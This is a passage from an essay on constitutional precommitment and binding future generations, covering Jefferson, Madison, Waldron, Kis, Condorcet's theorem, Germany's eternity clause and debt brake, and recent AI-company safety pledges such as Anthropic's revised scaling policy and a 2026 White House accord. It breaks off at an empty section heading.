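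Under his method, a rule's term might never end if some of the later adults are new kinds of mind that do not age, as AI systems might turn out to be. Few of these minds would die after renewing a rule, so its term could continue even if newcomers outnumbered them many times over. Counting arrivals instead of deaths would be fairer to the newcomers.

### Madison's replies

Madison replied in February 1790 that Jefferson's doctrine might apply to constitutions in theory, but he saw several practical objections. A government that people kept remaking would lose the respect that comes with age. Each renewal would encourage factions that might otherwise never form. And if the country failed to agree in time, the old constitution would expire with nothing to replace it, leaving the country without a lawful government.

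A country can avoid an interregnum by scheduling a review of its constitution and keeping it in force meanwhile. Elster mentions two early attempts. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for an elected council every seven years to propose any needed amendments. Poland's constitution of 1791 called for a special assembly every 25 years, but it was in force for only two years. Since 1846, New York's constitution has required a vote every twenty years on whether to hold a new convention. Voting no is about as close as a living generation comes to choosing a constitution it inherited, and a large majority did so in 2017.

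Madison's reply about lasting benefits was more fundamental. He argued that if the earth belongs to the living, it does so only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Borrowing to repel an invader also benefits the nation's grandchildren, so it is fair to ask them to help repay the loan. But later generations should not owe more than earlier ones gave them. The ban on digging meets this condition, since people gain more than they lose by staying away from the waste, although they could still complain that the founders had left it there. The land reserve does not, because it gives nothing to the people who have to go without the land.

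Madison also relied on tacit consent, the idea that people agree to established laws if they do not object to them. He argued that without tacit consent, even majority rule would not bind a person born into a society until she had expressly accepted that rule. This is a serious problem for Jefferson, who took majority rule for granted. But silence is evidence of agreement only if an objection could have changed something. If nobody can amend the 3,000-year rules, people may say nothing because they know that protest is useless. Silence is better evidence of agreement when a simple majority can repeal the rules at any time, but then the founders have hardly bound anyone.

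### A people that outlives its members

Defenders of constitutional precommitment can reply to Jefferson that the people who adopted the constitution and the people who live under it are one people, as a woman of sixty is the same person who married at thirty. *Ulysses Rebound* quotes Ronald Dworkin's comparison with a team, in which a player shares in the victory or defeat even if her own contribution made no difference. Dworkin thought that a genuine member of a political community can likewise regard its acts as her own, including those she voted against.

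Waldron replies that this puts too much strain on the ideas of self and agency that made precommitment attractive. He thinks a generation can perhaps bind itself, but not later generations. The comparison with a team supports him in one respect, since players usually choose to join and are free to leave, while most citizens were born into their country.

Dworkin's claim also applies only to *genuine* members of a community. He held that people are genuine members only if the community gives them a part in its decisions, a stake in them and some independence from them. The United States of 1787 gave enslaved people none of these, so by his standard its acts were not their acts. The same would be true of a new kind of mind that had to obey a constitution but had no vote and no protection under it.

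In *Freedom and Time* (2001), the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld rejects the assumption, which he finds in Jefferson, that people govern themselves only when they follow their present will. He argues that self-government takes time because it consists of making commitments and keeping them. A woman who reconsidered her marriage every morning would not be freer than one who stayed committed to it. He therefore concludes that the agent that governs itself is a people over many generations.

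Rubenfeld explains why a nation might honour a promise that no living citizen made. But a married woman can divorce, and she might not call the marriage her own commitment if she couldn't. His argument therefore gives more support to inherited rules that the heirs can revise than to rules they can never drop.

Over thousands of years, there may be no single people that both makes the commitment and is bound by it. Few present-day states have existed continuously for even one thousand years. Conquest, migration and merger could leave the ban on digging in force over a nation whose only connection to the founders is that it lives on the same land. Humanity as a whole may last longer, but it has no common government and has never acted as a team in Dworkin's sense.

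### Commitments nobody chose

Critics say that a constitution is not a real commitment for the living because they never chose it, and defenders reply that the living did choose it, indirectly. Rothwell rejects the assumption both sides share, that only a chosen commitment is real. She regards commitments as limits within which people make choices, and people need not have chosen the limits themselves. A daughter, for instance, may have to care for a father she did not choose. Rothwell readily accepts that constitutional precommitment is undemocratic and says that this is the point of a constitution.

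If Rothwell is right, an old rule can still be a commitment, and the 3,000-year rules could commit people not yet born as easily as their makers. But Ulysses's choice of the ropes both makes the arrangement his own commitment and entitles the crew to ignore his protests. Rothwell's argument would explain only how people can be committed without choosing to be, not why others may enforce the commitment against them. She allows that Jefferson and Waldron may be right to think it unfair for one generation's choices to bind the next. Feudal law also gave the children of serfs obligations they had not chosen, and this did not entitle a lord to enforce them.

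### Reasons for people who had no say

If the people bound by a lasting rule are not the people who made it, its defenders have to justify binding others. This is harder than justifying self-binding, because a person may accept a poor bargain for herself but may not impose one on someone else. Ulysses could accept being tied up to hear the Sirens' song, but his wish to hear it would not have justified tying up one of the rowers.

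The unborn cannot consent, so the justification for binding them must rest on reasons they could accept. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a standard of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It tests principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. The table applies it roughly to some of the rules discussed so far.

| Rule | Main reason for it | Could the people it binds accept that reason? |
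|---|---|---|
| No digging at the waste site | Digging would poison people | Yes, while the waste is dangerous |
| No abolition of elections | Each generation should be able to choose its government | Yes, since it protects their own choices |
| Shops closed on Sundays | A religious duty | Only if they share the religion |
| Land for the founders' descendants | It enriches the founders' families | Only if they belong to those families |
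| No amendment on slave imports before 1808 | It protected the interests of slave states | Not if they were slaves |

The clause on slave imports was protected from amendment for only about twenty years, close to the term Jefferson proposed, so a short term is not enough to make a rule acceptable. A long-lasting rule can be acceptable if the reason for it lasts as long. The ban on digging should end when the waste is harmless, even if 3,000 years have not passed.

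New kinds of mind make such reasons harder to predict. A mind that runs on a computer deep underground might be in no danger from the waste. It would still have a reason not to poison others, but the founders could no longer appeal to its own safety. They can be more confident that it would want a way to object to the rule and get it changed, since that would be useful whatever else it wanted.

Elster reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*. He argues that framers should be impartial between generations as well as between persons, so a constitution should not reflect only the interests or values of those who wrote it, and should therefore be fairly easy to amend. In *Ulises revisitado* he also considers making framers wait, say, ten years before their decisions take effect, so that they would know less about who would gain. He calls the idea utopian,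 because countries usually write constitutions in a crisis and cannot wait.

Easy amendment is risky if later people do lose their judgment. A majority that votes to dig at the waste site may have panicked or been swindled, or it may calmly disagree with the founders about the danger.

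## Whether later majorities are weak or simply disagree

In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton, whom Rothwell quotes in *Ulysses Rebound*, called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Stockton assumed that the people who adopt a constitution are saner than those who later want to remove its limits. But a majority that votes to dig at the waste site may have spent ten years studying the rock. If it is wrong about the danger, the founders could have made the same kind of mistake. Waldron thinks most disputes about constitutional rights are like this.

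### Waldron's objections

Waldron thinks a delay is enough to deal with mass hysteria, so he does not accept hysteria as a reason to permanently require a two-thirds vote or to let judges overrule the majority.

People who want stronger protection often fear that majorities will crush minorities. Waldron calls this a "predatory view of human nature" and thinks it is hard to reconcile with a belief in rights. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review of his book *Law and Disagreement* (1999), explains that saying a woman has rights means trusting her to think morally and to consider other people's interests. It is then odd to say that she and her fellow citizens can't be trusted to decide what those rights are.

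Waldron thinks citizens disagree about rights for the same reasons philosophers do, namely that the questions are hard and there is no agreed method for answering them. Suppose 60 per cent of a country once thought that free speech covers insults to religion, and 40 per cent think so now. This change can happen without anyone becoming irrational, and it doesn't show that the earlier majority, rather than the later one, expressed the people's true will.

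*Law and Disagreement* applies the point to one person. Bridget has wavered between religious views and finally decides to believe in a personal God. To protect this belief from her own doubts, she locks up her library and gives the keys to a friend, telling her never to return them. Months later, the doubts return and Bridget asks for the keys. A friend holding a drinker's car keys can see that he is drunk, but Bridget's friend sees no such impairment. If the friend refuses, she chooses between two considered views, and her only reason for preferring the first is that it came first. Bridget has also locked away evidence that could show her whether she was right. A ban on digging would have the same fault if it also banned research on the waste.

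Judges raise a separate problem because, unlike Ulysses's crew, they have to interpret their orders. To decide whether a punishment is "cruel and unusual", a judge needs an opinion about cruelty, as does anyone else who applies the phrase, including an AI system. The judge therefore has to settle the hardest part herself, although the analogy assumes that she only carries out a decision already made. Waldron argues that even if there are moral facts, a judge can only impose her opinion of them on people who hold a different one.

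Waldron points out that people also disagree about who is most likely to decide correctly, which makes it hard to assign power on that basis. Some trust judges because they have no stake in the outcome, while others think people with a stake decide more responsibly. Some value the wisdom of scholars, while others think scholars confuse plain moral questions. He concludes that a divided society should use a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* explains that, on his view, a majority vote in a legislature shows who won, without any claim that the winners were right.

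### Whether majority rule survives the same objections

Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argues that this reasoning would also undermine majority rule. Not every objection can count against a law. Someone may reject a policy because it gives too much power to the fairies, or reject every policy that does not make him king. Waldron therefore has to mean *reasonable* disagreement, and Estlund finds him committed to three claims that can't all be true:

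1. Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. Reasonable people disagree about everything to do with justice, fairness and legitimacy.
3. Majority decisions are legitimate if people reach them through fair deliberation.

If the first two claims are true, no government is legitimate, including one that follows the majority. Estlund would give up the second and accept that some sincere objections are unreasonable. Waldron replied at a conference in 1999 that a person has a duty to obey a law only if it can be justified to her, but that the state may enforce it against her even if it can't be. Estlund answers that a state with this permission could enforce the best laws without ever holding a vote.

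Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, argues that majority rule reflects one disputed view of what equal respect requires, so a society that adopts it has already taken a side in that dispute.

Fairness alone cannot explain why people prefer voting to tossing a coin, since a coin toss is perfectly fair. Waldron suggests that majority rule gives each person the greatest equal chance of deciding the outcome. Estlund accepts the mathematics. In a group of 101 where each of the other voters is as likely to vote yes as no, a voter has about an 8 per cent chance of breaking a tie, compared with about a 1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome if the group drew one ballot from a hat. But in a group of three, her chance of breaking a tie is 50 per cent, so if this were the reason for majority rule, the best legislature would be tiny. Waldron wants a large and varied legislature that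 deliberates, and Estlund thinks the natural reason to want one is that it is more likely to make wise decisions.

That brings back the problem of how people who disagree about the right answers can call a procedure reliable. Estlund replies that inquirers are nearly always in this position. A doctor who does not know whether a drug works can still know that a randomised trial is a better way to find out than asking the manufacturer. Estlund admits he has not shown that a similar case for democracy would be beyond reasonable objection.

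### How Kis changes the Ulysses argument

Kis accepts Waldron's points that later majorities are usually in their right minds and that judges use their own judgment, but denies that these rule out collective self-binding. In his view, the Ulysses story has a simple structure: an agent wants her correct decisions to prevail over her mistaken ones, so she authorises someone else to restrain her and keeps that person under control. This structure does not require that her mistakes come from a clouded mind or that she control the other person through exact orders.

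Kis replaces cognitive asymmetry, which compares the same agent at two times, with *epistemic asymmetry* between procedures. Two procedures are epistemically asymmetric when one is more likely than the other to reach correct decisions, whatever anyone's state of mind. He also replaces exact orders with the power to intervene afterwards.

| | Ulysses | Representative government | Judicial review |
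|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up a power | Ulysses | The voters | The legislature |
| Expected source of mistakes | The song clouds his judgment | Voters have little reason to inform themselves | Legislators have reason to defer to mistaken voters |
| Who receives the power | The crew | Elected representatives | Judges |
| How the giver keeps control | Exact orders in advance | Voting representatives out | Amending the constitution |

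The model also needs a replacement for the idea that the ropes served the real Ulysses. A citizen may lose a vote on a law she thinks unjust. If a more reliable procedure was available and would have blocked the law, she can suspect the majority of keeping the less reliable one for its own benefit. Kis thinks this would give her good grounds to believe that her community does not treat her as an equal. If the procedure used was at least as reliable as any alternative, she lacks those grounds. She can still think the law is wrong, but she has reason to support the procedure that produced it.

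### Condorcet's theorem and the uninformed voter

Kis tries out the model on representative government, which he thinks is more reliable than direct popular votes. Rousseau thought the opposite, and a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet seems to support him. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that each voter picks it with probability p, and that voters make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

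P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. The table shows the result when each voter is slightly better or worse than a coin flip.

| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

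Adding voters makes a majority more reliable if voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if they are more likely to be wrong. In the first case, all citizens should vote on everything.

Kis objects that p does not stay the same as the electorate grows. Learning about a public question takes time that people could spend on their work or families, and it affects the result only if their vote is decisive. If there are 1,000,001 voters and all the others vote at random, one voter's chance of breaking a tie is about 1 in 1,250, roughly a hundredth of the chance in an assembly of 101. If the electorate leans even slightly one way, the chance is far smaller. Voters therefore have good reason to stay uninformed, which political scientists call *rational ignorance*.

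Ignorance does no harm if people's mistakes cancel out, but Kis thinks people often err in the same direction. For example, people who don't notice some of the taxes they pay think public services are cheaper than they are and demand too many. He thinks the same can happen with questions of principle. To judge whether same-sex couples should be able to marry, people have to understand what marriage would mean to those couples, and most voters have little occasion to learn this.

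Representatives are better placed to learn. Politics is their job, taxpayers pay for their expert advice, and each has a realistic chance of affecting the result. They also have to win votes beyond their own social group, so they have reason to listen to people unlike themselves. A few hundred people can hold an orderly debate with deadlines and amendments, which millions can't.

This does not yet show that representatives decide better. If everyone's errors were independent, a million voters who were each right 51 per cent of the time would almost certainly choose correctly by majority vote, while 101 representatives who were each right 60 per cent of the time would do so about 98 per cent of the time. Kis's argument therefore works only if voters share mistakes more than representatives do. His examples show that voters sometimes share mistakes, but not how often. Representatives who follow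 the same party leader or listen to the same lobbyists also share mistakes.

### Control without exact orders

Representatives who vote as they think best may vote against what their supporters wanted. Kis argues that this matters to voters even though a single ballot almost never decides anything. Kis imagines a voting machine that sometimes reverses the result at random, counting every yes as a no. The machine treats all voters alike, but they would be right to feel insulted, because they meant their votes to count a certain way. If representatives may depart from those intentions, voters need another form of control, and Kis finds it mainly in their power to remove representatives at the next election.

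That power causes mistakes of its own, because a party may give in to a group of voters it is sure is wrong if it honestly believes its rivals would do more harm in office. Kis thinks this is tolerable when the mistake concerns a tax, but a person whose rights are violated has a serious complaint that no benefit to the majority outweighs. Judges have less reason to give in because they don't have to win elections. They must also hear that person's case even if she belongs to a group that no party needs.

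Eisgruber takes a similar view of judges, arguing that they may represent the people better than legislators do on some moral questions. He points out that voters choose in secret and give no reasons, and that candidates encourage them to consider their own interests. Ronald Reagan, for example, asked Americans whether they were better off than four years earlier, but no lawyer could put that question to an appeal court as a reason for deciding a case. Eisgruber adds that Waldron's complaint against courts, that they deny most citizens a vote on the final decision, also applies to Congress, which has only 535 members.

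Judges also need a check on their power, and Kis relies on the legislature's power to amend the constitution, which he thinks should be difficult to use but within reach of a broad and lasting coalition. A legislature without enough votes for an amendment can revise the law that the judges struck down and pass it again. By this standard, a clause that nobody may amend is hard to defend, because it leaves no lawful way to overrule a mistaken judgment. Kis accepts that only comparisons of many democracies over long periods could settle whether judicial review leads to better decisions.

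### The constitution as a living tree

The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow takes a different approach to the fact that judges interpret constitutions. *Democracy and the Living Tree Constitution* (Waluchow 2011) traces this approach to a case about the Canadian Senate. The British North America Act of 1867 allowed the governor general to appoint "qualified Persons" to the Senate, and the prime minister refused to consider Emily Murphy, a magistrate from Alberta, because she was a woman. Murphy and four other women took the question to the Supreme Court of Canada, which ruled against them. In 1929 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reversed the decision. Lawmakers in 1867 had almost certainly not meant to include women, but the judges wrote that the Act had planted "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits".

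On this view, judges develop the meaning of an entrenched right case by case, much as common-law courts have done with words such as "negligent" and "reasonable", so the right does not fix one generation's opinion of what it requires. In an earlier article, *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), Waluchow finds "considerable truth" in the comparison with Ulysses, but he rejects fixed precommitments and gives a different reason for binding. People can recognise that they reason with conflicting evidence, vague concepts and backgrounds that affect how they see things. They may then want a body less subject to these difficulties to check their decisions, even if they do not think of themselves as predators. On this reasoning, Bridget would tell her friend to ask why she wanted the keys, and to return them if the answer was good.

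Canada's Charter of Rights, adopted in 1982, also limits what judges can do. Under section 33, a legislature can override many of the rights for five years and then renew the override. In New Zealand, courts can't strike down a law for violating the Bill of Rights, and the attorney-general has to tell parliament when a bill appears to conflict with it.

The living tree gives later generations some flexibility but makes it harder to say what the founders bound them to. If judges interpret the constitution according to their own views, Waldron's objection returns. Waluchow doesn't think it is enough to answer that Canadians adopted the Charter democratically, since a people could also vote for one-man rule without making it democratic. He answers partly by distinguishing people's moral opinions from their authentic moral commitments. A majority may be committed to equality and yet hold an opinion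 about marriage that conflicts with it. A court could then claim to hold people to what they already believe.

The philosopher Natalie Stoljar argues that this distinction works only if whether a commitment is "authentic" depends partly on its content, which undermines Waluchow's purely procedural account of democratic self-government. The distinction also helps only where people share the deeper commitment. Bridget's friend could not settle Bridget's doubts by asking what she was really committed to, because Bridget was unsure what that was.

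### Binding people to procedures and to values

Kis's argument gives a people good reason to bind itself to procedures that make mistakes less likely. For example, the law could require an independent study, a hearing for nearby residents and a second vote before anyone digs at the waste site. People who disagree about the danger can agree that these steps would help them judge it. The argument gives much less support to the ban on digging itself, because the ban's value depends on a claim about danger, which later people may be able to assess better than the founders could.

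Condorcet's model also shows the drawback of entrenchment. Suppose 101 voters, each right 55 per cent of the time, consider repealing an old rule. Under majority rule they make the wrong choice about 16 per cent of the time, whether the rule is good or bad. If repeal takes two thirds of the votes, they will almost never repeal a good rule, but they will repeal a bad one less than 1 per cent of the time. If repealing a good rule is as harmful as keeping a bad one, the two-thirds requirement reduces errors only when fewer than about 16 per cent of proposed repeals would be right. A founder who entrenches a disputed view about property or religion must assume that she is very likely right, or that a mistaken repeal would be far worse than keeping a mistaken rule.

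A defender of fixed rights would say that this draws the line between procedures and values in the wrong place. People can't correct their mistakes if the majority jails its critics or takes away their votes, so free speech and the right to vote are part of any reliable procedure. Kis goes further and holds that a community governs itself only so far as it treats each member as an equal. A majority that votes to enslave a minority, however carefully it deliberates, is ruling people it has shut out of the community. Protection against slavery would therefore be a condition of self-government, like fair elections.

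Waldron would reply that people also disagree about what equal treatment requires. That is true of many rights, but Estlund's argument shows that nobody who believes in legitimate government can treat every disagreement as reasonable, and a defender of slavery's disagreement is probably unreasonable. Waldron's reply is stronger against longer lists of rights. *Constitutions as Living Trees* notes that some Canadians think their Charter should have protected private property, but few if any call the Charter illegitimate for leaving it out. Someone who wants to entrench a right to property has to argue that the right is just and that a later majority would be wrong to limit it, even if that majority decided calmly.

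## Whether a society can hold itself to a commitment

A society with good reasons to entrench a rule must still find people among its own members to enforce it. Ulysses's crew could not hear the Sirens, but a society's judges and officials face the same temptations as everyone else, and they hold office under laws that the society can change. Rules are also weaker than the ropes that held Ulysses. Sánchez-Cuenca points out that people can always override a rule, because it holds only as long as they believe it does.

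### Whether a rule can protect itself

Germany's Basic Law shows how far a written rule can bind a society. Under Article 79, an amendment needs the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. The article's third paragraph, which lawyers call the eternity clause, bans amendments that affect human dignity, democracy or the division of the country into states. But the paragraph does not explicitly protect itself from amendment, so the same two-thirds majorities might be able to repeal it and then abolish elections.

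Sánchez-Cuenca thinks this way out remains open. Most German constitutional lawyers disagree, arguing that the paragraph implicitly protects itself, since otherwise a majority could get around it by voting twice. Better drafting would not end the dispute, because even if the paragraph declared itself unamendable, people could ask whether that declaration could be amended. Somebody has to rule on the question, in Germany the Federal Constitutional Court, and the clause's strength depends on the judges' willingness to reject an amendment and everyone else's willingness to obey them. Article 146 also provides for the Basic Law to lapse once the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to respect the same principles.

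The difficulty resembles the old puzzle of whether God could make a stone too heavy for him to lift. Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, sets out the legal version, in which a parliament's power is limited whether or not it can make a law that no later parliament may repeal. If it can, there is a law it cannot repeal, and if it cannot, there is a law it cannot make.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a parliament can be "omnipotent" in two consistent senses. A parliament with *continuing* omnipotence has full power at every moment, so it can never bind its successors. A parliament with *self-embracing* omnipotence can limit its own power, but once it has done so it is no longer omnipotent. Hart thought we cannot work out by logic which kind a country's parliament has, because that depends on the rule the country's courts and officials accept.

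British courts have treated each Parliament as free to repeal the laws of earlier ones, although Parliament may be able to bind itself to follow a stricter procedure. Law predicted in 2005 that British judges would accept any legislation to leave the European Union, whatever earlier Parliaments had intended. Parliament passed such legislation after the 2016 referendum, and the judges accepted it.

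Law retells an argument by the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast that rulers who cannot bind themselves to repay their debts must borrow at higher rates. In the seventeenth century, no law could stop the kings of England and France from repudiating their debts, so lenders charged them more than they charged the kings' wealthy subjects. After the revolution of 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and judges became harder to dismiss. North and Weingast argue that the Crown could then borrow far more at lower rates because lenders believed it would repay them. The French kings remained free to repudiate their debts and went bankrupt. In a later version of the article, Law notes that some economic historians doubt the story about interest rates, and that one study found rates rose at first because of the instability. Another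 found that the laws protecting judges did make government borrowing cheaper.

A court may help a government keep its word even when it cannot force the government to do so. American courts cannot order Congress to pay money out of the Treasury. In 1962 the Supreme Court had to consider whether the Court of Claims, which hears demands for payment against the United States, was a real court if Congress could ignore its judgments. Several justices answered that Congress had refused to pay only fifteen times in seventy years, a better record than that of private debtors. Congress usually paid without being forced to, and it had an interest in doing so because people charge a government more when they expect it to cheat them.

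### Three trade-offs

Sánchez-Cuenca argues that political commitments face three difficulties that Ulysses did not.

*The more credible a commitment is, the less likely people are to make it.* A commitment is credible if it is hard to undo, and whatever makes it hard to undo usually makes it hard to adopt. A government that controls a united legislature can pass a strict law in a week and repeal it just as quickly. Where power is divided, passing the law and repealing it are both difficult. Sánchez-Cuenca allows two exceptions. A constitution may need only a simple majority to adopt it but a larger one to amend it. Or, during a war or an economic crisis, people may agree to something that they could agree neither to adopt nor to undo in ordinary times.

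The more people need a commitment, the less likely it is to solve their problem. Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the song, but the political scientist Adam Przeworski objects that real governments have been under pressure all along, so they will commit themselves to the wrong thing. Suppose a government wants to stop subsidising loss-making mines. It may succeed if it binds itself before the miners suspect anything. But if it waits until they are on strike, they will demand a binding promise of more subsidies, and it may have to give one.

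Elster replied that temptation is not the only reason for commitments and that governments can sometimes choose a better moment to make them. Governments can also learn from past temptation. A king who has seized his subjects' money in every war may promise in peacetime not to do it in the next one, because he remembers how it hurt him.

*A more independent delegate makes a commitment more credible, but can more easily turn on the people who appointed him.* A drinker who gives a friend her car keys but can take them back at any moment hasn't bound herself, yet if she can't take them back, the friend may misuse her car. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks the answer is a limited transfer of power, and gives an American example. In 1930 Congress, under pressure from industries that wanted protection, passed the disastrous Smoot-Hawley tariff. Four years later it let the president cut tariffs through trade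 agreements, but by no more than half, for only three years, and after giving notice to anyone affected. A Democratic congressman said that Congress could always take the power back, while a Republican complained that it was abdicating. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks both exaggerated, since the president had real freedom for a time and Congress kept final authority.

Three later commitments test these claims.

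| Commitment | Needed to adopt it | Needed to drop it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit law, 1985 | An ordinary act | An ordinary act | Budget officials |
| German debt brake, 2009 | Two thirds of both chambers | Two thirds of both chambers | The constitutional court |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | A company decision | A company decision | The company |

### The American deficit law

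The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 was supposed to balance the federal budget by 1991. It set a lower deficit target for each year and required automatic spending cuts if Congress missed a target by a wide enough margin. Sánchez-Cuenca puts the 1991 deficit at $265 billion.

The law exempted important programmes from the cuts, and Congress could meet a target on paper with accounting tricks. In 1987 Congress postponed the targets. In 1990, when meeting them would have required far deeper cuts than most members would accept, it replaced them with limits on spending. Sánchez-Cuenca counts this as repeal. He thinks the decisive weakness was that Congress could undo the law as easily as it had passed it.

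Congress also had trouble finding someone to carry out the act. The act originally gave the comptroller general, whom Congress could remove, the final decision on the size of the cuts. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an officer who answered to Congress could not have this power. Congress then gave the job to the president's budget office, which had its own reasons to forecast small deficits.

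### The German debt brake

Germany's parliament put the country's limit, the debt brake, in the constitution in 2009. The rule applied in full to the federal government from 2016 and limits its structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for booms and slumps) to 0.35 per cent of national income. It was hard to adopt, but the two largest parties were governing together during a financial crisis and had the votes, which fits Sánchez-Cuenca's exception for extraordinary times.

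In March 2025 Germany's outgoing parliament loosened the debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing. Germans had elected a new Bundestag on 23 February, and it was due to meet on 25 March. The far-right AfD and the socialist Left would together hold slightly more than a third of its seats, enough to block a constitutional amendment. The AfD opposed more borrowing and the Left opposed borrowing for weapons, so the old Bundestag met again and approved the amendment on 18 March by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed. The Bundesrat agreed three days later. The amendment exempts defence spending above 1 per cent of national income from the limit, lets the federal states borrow a little, and permits a separate fund of €500 billion for infrastructure and climate protection.

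Supporters pointed to the Russian threat, the poor state of Germany's railways and bridges, and the risk that the United States would no longer defend Europe. Washington had suspended military aid to Ukraine on 3 March, a day before the plan became public. Critics replied that Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had defended the debt brake during the campaign and was now using a parliament that voters had already replaced. The constitutional court declined to stop the session, because the old Bundestag keeps its full powers until the new one meets.

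It is hard to say whether this was a lapse. The suspension of aid was new information, and a country may sensibly borrow to defend itself. But the condition of the bridges was already known in February, and the timing suggests that the parties feared the next parliament more than they distrusted their own judgment. The two-thirds rule did not prevent the change, but it meant the sponsors needed the Greens, who obtained €100 billion for climate measures in return. The same rule now protects the exemption, since a future parliament will need two thirds of both chambers to remove it.

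### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the precautions required for a model to its abilities. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. A copy of a later announcement, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, repeats the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

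Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. The company now separates the precautions it will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of safety plans, which its announcement describes as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments (Anthropic, 2026). It also promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), an anonymous critique, Anthropic would now pause only if its own leaders decided both that it was ahead in the race and that the danger was material. The critique also quotes the new policy's claim that a pause by one developer while others carried on "could result in a world that is less safe".

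Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

- It could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.
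- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might find the strictest precautions impossible. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was blunter about competition. Futurism quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

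In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected that some people would be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Commenters disputed whether readers could have known this. One pointed to an earlier statement that developers would delay their models "if needed", and thought it would be odd for this to include an unstated "unless others do not".

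In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that breaking a promise does harm even if the promise was a mistake and the reasons for breaking it are good. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep, but feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

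Law distinguishes an *effective* commitment, which has to restrain the person who makes it, from a *persuasive* one, which only has to convince others. In the eighteenth century, Robert Walpole's fund for repaying Britain's national debt reassured the public, although politicians kept taking money from it. Anthropic wanted its policy to be both effective and persuasive. It had some success in persuading others, since by Anthropic's account OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. As a restraint, it made the company build better filters against misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. Nobody found out whether the promise to pause would have held, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the most trouble.

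The case fits Sánchez-Cuenca's first two claims closely. Anthropic could make the promise without anyone's agreement and drop it the same way. The promise mattered most if rivals pressed ahead, but when they did, the company stopped believing in it. Anthropic learned after 2023 that the tests were ambiguous, which is a fair reason to change a rule, but competition was foreseeable from the start. If the temptation is to keep up with rivals, an exception that applies when rivals do not stop releases the company from its promise just when it is tempted to break it. Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would do no good. If so, its original promise failed the premise of proportion, and the company should have made it unmistakably conditional.

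### The White House accord

Companies that make a promise together have less to fear from one another, because each gives something up only if the others do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". The accord has no legal force, and the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting without signing.

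Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord has no common auditor and no single method of testing. An auditor that a company picks and pays is unlikely to act against it, so it can do little to make the company's promise believable. The accord also commits companies to less than Anthropic once promised on its own. None of its four layers requires a company to stop training a model.

Officials have since added deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories met its members on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards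 for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that January date. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, though the White House announced no penalty for companies that break it.

### Commitments that hold too well

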